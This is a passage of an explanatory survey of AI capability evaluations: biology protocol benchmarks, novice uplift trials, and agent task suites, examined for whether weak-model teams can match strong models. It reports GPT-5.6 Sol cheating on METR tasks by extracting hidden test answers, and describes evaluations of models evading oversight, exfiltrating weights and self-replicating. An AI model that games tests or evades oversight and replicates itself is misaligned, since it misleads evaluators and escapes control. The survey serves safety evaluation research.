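*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal et al., 2026) groups three benchmarks in which a protocol contains a planted critical mistake and the model must find the step responsible. ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology research questions. BioLP-bench covers 11 common laboratory techniques and also includes harmless changes that the model must ignore, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses expert-created error scenarios, and the model must correct the error as well as identify it.

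*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test built from about 27,000 published protocols. In some questions, a program shuffles the steps and the model must put them back in order. In others, the model must say whether a step contains an error, such as a wrong quantity.

BenchBench-Protocol has 149 questions based on differences between published protocols and versions that scientists had adapted on Benchling, a software platform for laboratories. A model receives the published protocol and a scientist's question, can search the internet, and writes a free-text answer. Another model marks the answer against a list of points that a correct response should cover.

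| Benchmark | What the model must do | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a protocol | 43.8% | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| BioLP-bench | Find the mistake and ignore harmless changes | 25.0% | gpt-oss-120b |
| BioProBench, error questions | Say whether a step contains an error | 64.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| BioProBench, ordering questions | Restore the full order of the steps | 51.8% | Best of ten models |
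| BenchBench-Protocol | Adapt, check or repair a published protocol | 59.2% | Claude Opus 5 |

These percentages are not comparable. Random guessing would get about half of the BioProBench error questions right, so 64.8% is a modest result. BenchBench-Protocol gives partial credit, and its designers chose difficult questions. The BioProBench models date from early 2025 or before, and the BioLP-bench figure is the best score among only four models, all free to download.

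An expert score makes such results easier to interpret, because even experts can fall well short of 100%. OpenAI reports that experts scored 54% on ProtocolQA, about ten points above GPT-5.3-Codex. Sivakumar and colleagues did not measure expert performance, although at least two scientists with doctorates reviewed every question.

On BenchBench-Protocol, the eight models other than Opus 5 scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, and worse when the answer depended on tacit knowledge or an expert's judgment of the best approach. Singhal's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* gives examples of answers that sounded sensible but failed in practice. Some treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it was not, and others missed small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

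Sivakumar and colleagues leave teams of models to future work, but they do report what happens when a model makes ten attempts and the marker keeps the best one. Kimi K3, an open model, scored 45.7% on a single attempt. Ten attempts recovered 31.5% of the marks it had missed, which gives

0.457 + 0.315 × (1 − 0.457) = 0.63

or slightly more than Opus 5 scored with one attempt. Opus 5 also improved with ten attempts, to about 75%. Both gains depend on a marker who already has the list of correct points. A team of weak models would have to recognise its best answer without that list, and in a laboratory this often means running the experiment.

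Giving each model the questions it is best at would probably not help much. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the models differed much more in overall ability than in which areas of biology they handled well. In Pushkin and Abbé's puzzle experiments, by contrast, different models failed on mostly different steps.

### Why good answers may not add up to an experiment

All five benchmarks score each question separately, so they measure performance on subtasks. These scores can show that weak models lack a skill, but even a high score can't show that the models would complete an experiment.

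The person who writes a question has already decided which observations matter. In the yeast example, the question mentions the open window, but a student in a real laboratory would have to notice it. The student would also have to consider leaking balloons, old yeast, a faulty scale and the possibility of two causes at once.

Mistakes in a written test also don't carry over from one question to the next. A model that misdiagnoses the yeast problem loses one mark and starts the next question with correct information. In the laboratory, the student would change the wrong thing, lose another day, and begin the next attempt with a wrong diagnosis. The model that works on the next step would start from the same wrong diagnosis.

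The ordering questions in BioProBench are a small example of how a model can order most pairs of steps correctly and still get the whole sequence wrong. The top model scored 0.81 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 90% of its pairs were right. But no model restored the complete order more than 51.8% of the time, and the best model did much worse on longer sequences. Missing and extra steps caused many of the failures.

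A team also needs to check its work, and Liu and colleagues found that models varied widely in how they did this. GPT-4 Turbo found only 16% of the errors, though 80% of its error reports were right. DeepSeek-R1 found 66%, and 62% of its reports were right. A team that used GPT-4 Turbo as its checker would pass most faulty steps to the next member. With DeepSeek-R1, it would catch more of them but spend time on many false alarms.

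### ABC-Bench and the laboratory robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks, in which a model uses software tools to produce something a program can check. In one task, the model writes a script for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid between containers. In another, it designs pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence, a routine job in molecular biology. The third task is dual-use and concerns a biosecurity safeguard.

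Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. They also paid biologists with programming experience to try the tasks without AI, for up to five hours each. Between nine and 13 of these experts attempted each task, and they averaged 33% on the DNA design task, 20% on the robot task and 22% on the dual-use task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 100% on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on DNA design. Some of the experts' errors were in programming, so their low scores don't reflect only gaps in biology knowledge.

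Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the dual-use task, so Liu and colleagues' claim that every model outperformed the median expert on all three tasks can't be true for those models on that task. Refusals are a particular problem for a decomposition test. If the strong model refuses and the weak models do not, the experimenter has no score for the strong model alone and can't calculate the PGR.

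The researchers then tried the robot task in a laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model received the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and a list of what each container held. It calculated the volumes and wrote the script. A human assistant loaded the script and, if it failed to start, gave the model the exact error message. The model usually fixed each error in one attempt. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs produced the correct DNA.

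Three successes on one well-documented procedure are limited evidence, but they do show the value of checks. o4-mini did better in the laboratory than in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because the model did not always use the simulator to check its work, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the script ran. An experimenter comparing a weak team with a strong model should therefore require the same checks of both. Otherwise, the result may depend on which of them happens to check its work.

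ABC-Bench is not a wholly safe proxy. One of its three tasks is openly dual-use, the other two correspond to steps on a possible path to harm, and several Claude models refused more than half of the DNA design attempts. Access to the full suite should be restricted, although the robot task with harmless DNA could serve as a proxy by itself. The three tasks also leave out parts of the path, and Liu and colleagues scored them separately, so the results don't show whether one model's output would have worked as the next model's input.

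### The trial with 153 novices

The strongest test of whether help with separate steps adds up is a trial by the research organisation Active Site. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet.

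The participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these model a workflow for making a virus. Staff gave the participants goals but no protocols, and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

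Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial's main outcome, success at all three tasks in the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) achieved this. The table's counts for individual tasks are derived from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | With language models (of 77) | Internet only (of 76) |
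|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| Core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without, which is a significant difference. Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the number of comparisons, so this result could be due to chance. The group with language models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

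Far fewer people finished than the researchers expected. They planned for success rates of 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without, and a separate group of experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27% and 12%. The low completion rates left the trial with little power to detect a difference. If language models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, a trial of this size would have found a significant effect only about 36% of the time. The main result is therefore weak evidence that language models don't help, although it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

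Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval is wide because so few people completed most of the tasks, and it includes the possibility that language models reduce the chance of success. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome.

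If a benefit of 1.42 multiplied across the three tasks in the core sequence, the overall benefit would be

1.42³ = 2.9

For the core sequence, the same statistical model gave an estimate of only 1.32, and the observed ratio was 0.79. These results are too uncertain to show that benefits at separate steps don't accumulate, but they provide no evidence that the benefits multiply.

The language models looked more helpful when Hong and colleagues measured partial progress. They tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of DNA assembly, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. The 21 favorable results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. Participants who used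 the models asked for their first materials sooner but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

Hong and colleagues deliberately chose materials so that participants could not use the product of one task in another. This made the trial safe but limited what it could show. "Completing the core sequence" meant passing three separate tests, and participants never had to cope with poor material from an earlier stage of their own work. They also didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, which Hong and colleagues list among the reasons the results may not apply to a complete project.

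The trial measured what each person could do alone, and a group that divided the work might do better. With language models, 16% of people assembled the DNA and 18% produced the virus, which they could attempt only after growing cells successfully. If ten such people worked separately, the chance that at least one of them would succeed at each of these two tasks would be about

(1 − 0.844^10) × (1 − 0.818^10) = 0.71

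compared with 5% for one person who must do everything. The same calculation for the group with only the internet gives 0.62. Most of the improvement would come from having ten people and much less from the language models. The calculation leaves out the difficulty of passing work between people, which the trial did not test.

The trial used models from mid-2025, mainly OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 became available to participants about two weeks before the end. Developers have since released several newer generations. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case. A repeat with current models might find a larger benefit, particularly in DNA assembly, where the models' errors were part of the problem.

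### Two other studies of novices

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger benefit on tasks that participants completed at a computer. The researchers, from Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, and 47 with programming experience worked on longer tasks that took up to 13 hours.

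Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with language models, or about 3.4 times as high. The reported "4.16 times more accurate" is an odds ratio. Even a factor of 3.4 is above the top of the range that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. Both studies relied mainly on models of the same generation, so better models can't explain much of the difference between their results.

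The novices with language models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This comparison favours the novices somewhat, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone did better than novices who had access to it. For example, the novices scored 25% on a test of molecular biology, and the best model scored 49%. The novices could consult several models and compare their answers, so each novice was somewhat like the coordinator of a team of models. A coordinator who can't tell which member is right may do worse than the best member would alone. The same problem could affect a team of weak models in which one chooses between the others' answers.

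On one long design task, language models made no clear difference (53% with them and 58% without). Both groups had received the paper that describes the main method, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it replaced most of what the models would have contributed. If so, the expert-written paper had much the same effect as supplying a decomposition. The result is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

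Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had earlier run a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. In a three-day task, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

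On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it succeeded. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference of that size in favour of o1 about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without it, although the paper's description of the internet group adds up to only two. Most of the failures came on the second day, when three of five people with o1 and one of four without it completed the work. Everyone who reached the third day finished. Staff helped people who were stuck, which probably raised both groups' results.

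### Why written and physical results differ

The obvious explanation is that language models can provide knowledge but not manual skill, and some evidence supports this. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model. A video can show how a healthy dish of cells looks or how to hold a pipette, which is hard to convey in text. At Los Alamos, an early version of the trial used a model that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

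Yet the pattern of successes in the Active Site trial does not fit this explanation well. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet. Far fewer succeeded at assembling DNA, which involves more planning and calculation. For these novices, choosing the right design and materials seems to have been at least as much of a bottleneck as manual skill. An experimenter who assumes that hands-on work is always the hardest part could choose the wrong proxy.

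The way novices use language models may also matter. Experts usually write benchmark questions, and they know which details to include and what to call them. A novice may overlook important details, describe them badly, or fail to recognise a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues point out that 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image, even though much of the work depended on how things looked. However, participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, so heavier use is probably not enough.

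These explanations have different implications for a team of weak models. If the obstacle is manual skill, a strong model and a weak team may get the same poor results. If the obstacle is choosing the right design, a strong model may have a large advantage. If novices ask the wrong questions, several weak models could help by asking for missing details and checking one another's advice. In its summary of the computer-based study, Scale AI argues that evaluation should move from single questions to interactive tasks. Only interactive tasks could distinguish between these explanations.

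### Trained staff and automated laboratories

A common reply to the Active Site trial is that an attacker might not need to do the practical work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two novice studies, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. The barriers in the laboratory trial would then largely disappear, and the better results from the computer-based study would become more relevant. The commentary calls for a controlled experiment to test this arrangement.

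The three successful robot runs in ABC-Bench lend the reply some support, but someone still had to install the equipment, buy a commercial kit, place the materials in the right containers and tell the model where they were. The procedure was also standard, with published instructions. Automation is likely to remove the manual bottleneck first in routine procedures like this, and later, if at all, in work where someone must judge by eye whether a step has succeeded.

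Trained staff would remove more of the bottleneck, but they change the threat. A group with a skilled biologist already has much of the knowledge that the AI would otherwise provide, and staff at a commercial laboratory might recognise a dangerous request and refuse it. An experimenter should state who is assumed to do the practical work, because this determines which steps the models have to replace.

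### What a direct test would add

The novice studies measure uplift, and none compares a team of weaker models with a stronger one. Participants in the Active Site trial could use several of the best models then available, so the trial can't show whether weaker models would have given the same help.

Repeating that trial with the five arms of a decomposition test would be impractical. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10% in the completion rate, each arm would need about

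(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² = 431

people, or more than 2,000 in all. A better design would remove the differences between novices. The same robot or trained technician could carry out the instructions from every arm exactly as written, without knowing which models had produced them. Any difference in results would then come from the instructions.

The procedure should be harmless from start to finish, so that the product of each stage can safely go into the next. The test would then cover the connections between stages that Hong and colleagues had to leave out. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing such a procedure into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing an earlier one, with an objective measurement at the end of each. A decomposition test could use these segments to compare runs that continue with their own material,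 good or bad, with runs that restart each segment with correct material. The first would give the end-to-end score, and the second would give the subtask score and show where the bottleneck is.

The experimenter would also have to match budgets differently than in computer-based tests. Extra answers from a cheap model cost very little, but each physical attempt uses materials and can take several days. A weak team that votes on its instructions before anyone enters the laboratory might cost no more than a strong model, but one that needs ten failed experiments to find the right instructions would cost far more, even if it used fewer tokens. The experimenter should therefore give every arm the same number of physical attempts.

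## Task suites for autonomous agents

The biology trials measured what people can do with AI help. Task suites for autonomous agents are proxies for threats in which an AI acts without human help to keep itself running, acquire money or computing power, or do research. Research is included because an AI that could do AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

Researchers build these suites in two ways. One is to split the feared activity into components and test each separately. The other is to collect ordinary software and research tasks, time people on them, and use those times to measure how long a task the AI can complete.

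### Testing self-replication in components

In 2023, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources and evade human oversight. According to ARC's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, the models could not plan and carry out the whole activity, but they had some success at necessary parts of it, such as browsing the internet and getting people to do things for them.

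Google DeepMind's 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations split longer tasks into milestones, so that a model earned credit for partial progress. If the agent works straight through, the milestones show how far it gets before it fails. Experimenters can also score each subtask separately by restarting the agent at each milestone with correct earlier work.

RepliBench, from the UK's AISI, covers self-replication, in which an AI copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, which cover obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto that computing power, and keeping access to it. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The five best models were good at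 the early stages, such as obtaining computing power and money, but struggled with the later ones. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, but developers have released several generations of models since then.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to do so spontaneously. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would require several actions in sequence without detection. Suppose the four areas form a chain and a model succeeds in each 60% of the time, independently. It would complete the chain in 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of attempts. If the 60% is an average of 90% in the two early areas and 30% in the two later ones, the figure falls to 0.9² × 0.3² ≈ 7%.

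Testing components separately also leaves out the work of joining them. If an agent rents a computer in one test and installs a program on a different, prepared computer in another, it never has to deal with having rented a machine that is too small. Component scores can also understate the danger, because a person might do the one step that a model fails.

RepliBench provides a decomposition of its task but no end-to-end test, so it can show where weaker models get stuck but can't provide the whole-task scores needed to calculate a PGR. In the 2025 results, the five best models had the same weak point, so dividing the work among them would probably not have removed it. A harmless task with similar stages could provide the missing end-to-end score. For example, an agent in a closed simulation could move a small shop's website to a new host, pay with simulated money, and keep the site online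 for a simulated month while bills come due and software breaks.

### Ordinary tasks with human times

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite that combines HCAST, RE-Bench and some shorter software tasks. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) has 189 tasks in 78 families, according to *Think Fast* (2026), and covers programming, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its public tasks include building a basic web server and answering questions about research papers. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems. Most of these tasks are harmless, but the cybersecurity tasks need the same precautions as other hacking exercises.

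The current version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempted each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate. The AI usually attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

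AI's *50% time horizon* is the human working time of tasks that it completes half the time. It measures difficulty, and says nothing about how long the AI itself works. GPT-4's horizon, for example, is about 4 minutes. To find the horizon, METR fits a curve that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon from the same curve, so that figure depends partly on the curve's assumed shape.

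### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as the half-life:

p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time completes two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives

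t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's estimates were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

Ord suggested that long tasks might be chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each subtask in turn. If so, a team could probably help a lot by checking each subtask and repeating any that failed.

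Ord's model fits later AI models less well. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 289 × 0.322 = 93 minutes, but METR's estimate on the same suite was 27 minutes. METR has since enlarged the suite and corrected an error in its fits. The table uses the newer values, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October 2026.

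| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's model | 80% horizon by METR's curve (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 min | 186 min (96–402) |

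Opus 4.5's shortfall is now much smaller, and the prediction of 95 minutes lies within METR's interval. But all six models fall short of Ord's prediction. They attempted the same tasks, so the shared shortfall is weaker evidence than six separate experiments would be. Still, it suggests that the tasks are not uniform chains of steps.

### Why the model may fail

The tasks may differ in how hard they are per minute, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote. If an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 40 hours on the other half, its 80% horizon over the whole suite is 22 minutes and its 50% horizon is 140 minutes. The ratio is 0.15, less than half of what Ord's formula gives, even though every task fits his model.

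METR's data show large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help mainly with the mixed third. They may also produce successes on some of the tasks it always fails, since an agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 74% chance of failing six times in a row.

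Alternatively, the failure rate may fall as a task goes on, for instance because an agent that has survived the early decisions is on the right track. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this explanation after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale, and k determines how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k to be about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/0.6) = 0.15 of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5.

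Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a horizon curve is not enough to determine which of these explanations is correct. Whenever a curve of METR's type has an 80% horizon that is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced exactly the same curve. All six models in the table meet this condition.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether an agent's failure rate is constant within a task. Suppose that each task has its own difficulty Z and that an agent completes a task of length t with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is the chance of one success on an equally difficult task that is 2^(1/k) times as long. If the failure rate is constant (k = 1), two successes on one-hour tasks should be as common as one success on two-hour tasks.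 If they are more common, k is above 1 and the failure rate rises during the task.

In Zhao's main analyses of METR's data, no model's interval was entirely within the range indicating a falling failure rate. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, the whole interval indicated a rising failure rate. But when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times, this was true of none of the ten. The method also assumes that runs are independent, so a fault that affected several runs at once could look like a rising failure rate. Zhao is the sole author and says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, so the result needs an independent check.

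Task length may also measure difficulty without indicating anything about steps. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt as a game between two rated players, the agent and the task, where the task's rating depends on its length. In the standard formula for such ratings, the agent wins with probability h/(h + t). This is METR's curve with β = 1, and it puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It fits the data about as well as Ord's model without assuming a chain of subtasks.

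Human completion time may also be an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with time outside that range. Opus 4.5's original 80% horizon of 27 minutes was inside this range, where a small change in success rate can move the horizon by many minutes.

Even a few faulty tasks would lower the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. If set-up errors made 10% of tasks impossible and the rest followed Ord's model, the ratio would fall from 0.32 to 0.20. The 80% horizon would fall proportionally more because it allows an agent to fail only 20% of tasks, and the faulty tasks would account for half of those failures.

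### What this means for dividing a task

These explanations make different predictions about a team. Take a task that one agent completes half the time, and divide it into ten equal pieces for ten copies of that agent. Assume that each piece is a fresh start, that nothing is lost between agents, and that nobody checks the results. Under Hamilton's curve, the chance that all ten pieces succeed is

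0.5^(10^(1 − k))

With k = 1, the success rate stays at 50%. With k = 0.6, it drops to 18% because each new agent starts at the point where failure is most likely. With k = 1.5, it rises to 80% because no agent works long enough to reach the stage where failures become common.

If the low values of k come only from mixing easy and hard tasks, then k could be 1 within each task, and dividing the work would not hurt performance. Published horizons therefore can't show whether a long task decomposes. To find out, an experimenter could build the same task in several lengths, such as the first hour, the first two hours and the whole job, and run each version many times. Zhao recommends a similar design.

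Checking each piece would matter more than how long the pieces are. Early Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 17.4 hours, and Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is 49 minutes. A 17.4-hour task would split into about 21 pieces of 49 minutes, and Opus 4.5 would get them all right less than 1% of the time (0.8^21). If it could check every piece and retry the failures, it would need only about 27 attempts on average. This assumes that failures are independent and that someone can split the task this way, which may be the hardest part.

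### Long tasks and cheating

Time Horizon 1.1 becomes unreliable at the task lengths that now matter most, and METR warns against relying on measurements above 16 hours. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and the 95% interval for early Mythos Preview is 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

Cheating can change the result even more. METR defines it as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies to improve the score. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. Sol sometimes extracted information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the task.

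| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks if it had been unable to cheat. The problem extends beyond Sol. Metavert cites a May 2026 METR report in which reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

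In a decomposition test, the cheating rule can change the conclusion. Suppose that a weak model completes 10% of tasks, a weak team 38%, and a strong model 45% honestly and another 15% by cheating. If cheating counts as success, the PGR is

(38 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.56

and if it counts as failure, the PGR is

(38 − 10) / (45 − 10) = 0.80

The experimenter should choose one rule before the runs and publish the result under both rules. A team also needs a wider review than a lone model, because one agent may obtain an answer improperly and pass it to others, whose work then looks honest. METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat, so every arm should receive the same rules.

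On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest evaluation of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR tried to extend its measurements by adding more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

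### How well the suites suit a decomposition test

METR wants tasks that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces", so it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The suite may therefore be harder to divide than a real activity that consists of many separate attempts.

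In some respects, METR's tasks are probably easier to divide than the activities they stand in for. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so a coordinator can give each agent everything it needs in one message. An AI that had to support itself for months would need to remember its accounts, debts and promises, and change its plans as circumstances changed. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing, and that goals may change during a project. If the goals changed, a fixed division of the work would go out of date.

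METR's tasks are also more forgiving than real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of the differences: the tasks involve no other agents, few of the longer ones require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. A weak team that makes many mistakes benefits from all three. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

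Clean scoring always helps the experimenter, but it makes a task easier to divide only if the agents can run the checks themselves. They often can in programming, but research is harder to check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, nine of which could run a full research cycle by themselves. None of those built on language models demonstrated an externally validated check within that cycle. A team that does well on RE-Bench might therefore do much worse on research whose results can't be checked quickly.

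The most open-ended tasks have the opposite problem. If METR's staff find no AI-designed evaluation useful, the strong model scores zero, so there is no gap for a team of weaker models to close. For now, the most useful tasks are probably those in between, which a strong model can complete only by keeping track of its earlier decisions.

### Running teams on these tasks

OpenAI has reported results for a team of agents on a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 alone and 91.9 in a mode that hands parts of the work to subagents, which reduced the points it missed by about 28%. A strong model led the work, so the result does not show whether weaker models can replace a stronger one. Buntz does not say how much computing each mode used, so extra computing could account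 for the whole gain.

AISI estimates in its trends report that in late 2025, open models were about four months behind closed ones on a general benchmark index and up to eight months behind on METR's tasks. It suggests the gap may be wider on METR's tasks because open models do worse on long tasks, as two of them did on its cyber range. If so, dividing long tasks into shorter ones could help these weaker models. AISI also suggests that developers may tune open models for popular benchmarks. If that explains the difference, shorter tasks would not make the models more capable.

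Testing this with METR's tasks requires two models with very different time horizons. Early Mythos Preview's horizon is more than three times that of Opus 4.5, but if both have curves with β = 0.8, their success rates differ by at most about 25 percentage points. The difference is largest on tasks of about nine hours, and the suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Pairing Mythos Preview with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon is about an hour, would increase the maximum difference to about 52 points, on tasks of about four hours. Mythos Preview would complete about 76% of those tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 24%.

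METR's method for comparing people and AI at equal cost could also set the budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the *expenditure horizon*, the amount of money at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and counted labour, AI use and computing for experiments in dollars. Each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The same method could compare a weak team with a strong model, to show whether the team is cheaper for small improvements but falls behind on larger ones. A single pass mark would not show this difference.

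## How far a result on a stand-in carries to the real threat

When a weak team completes a proxy task about as well as a strong model, it still takes an argument to reach a conclusion about the real threat. The argument has three premises:

1. A weak team completed the proxy task about as well as a strong model did.
2. The proxy task and the target capability share the features that decide how well weak models can divide the work.
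3. The target capability has no extra bottleneck step.

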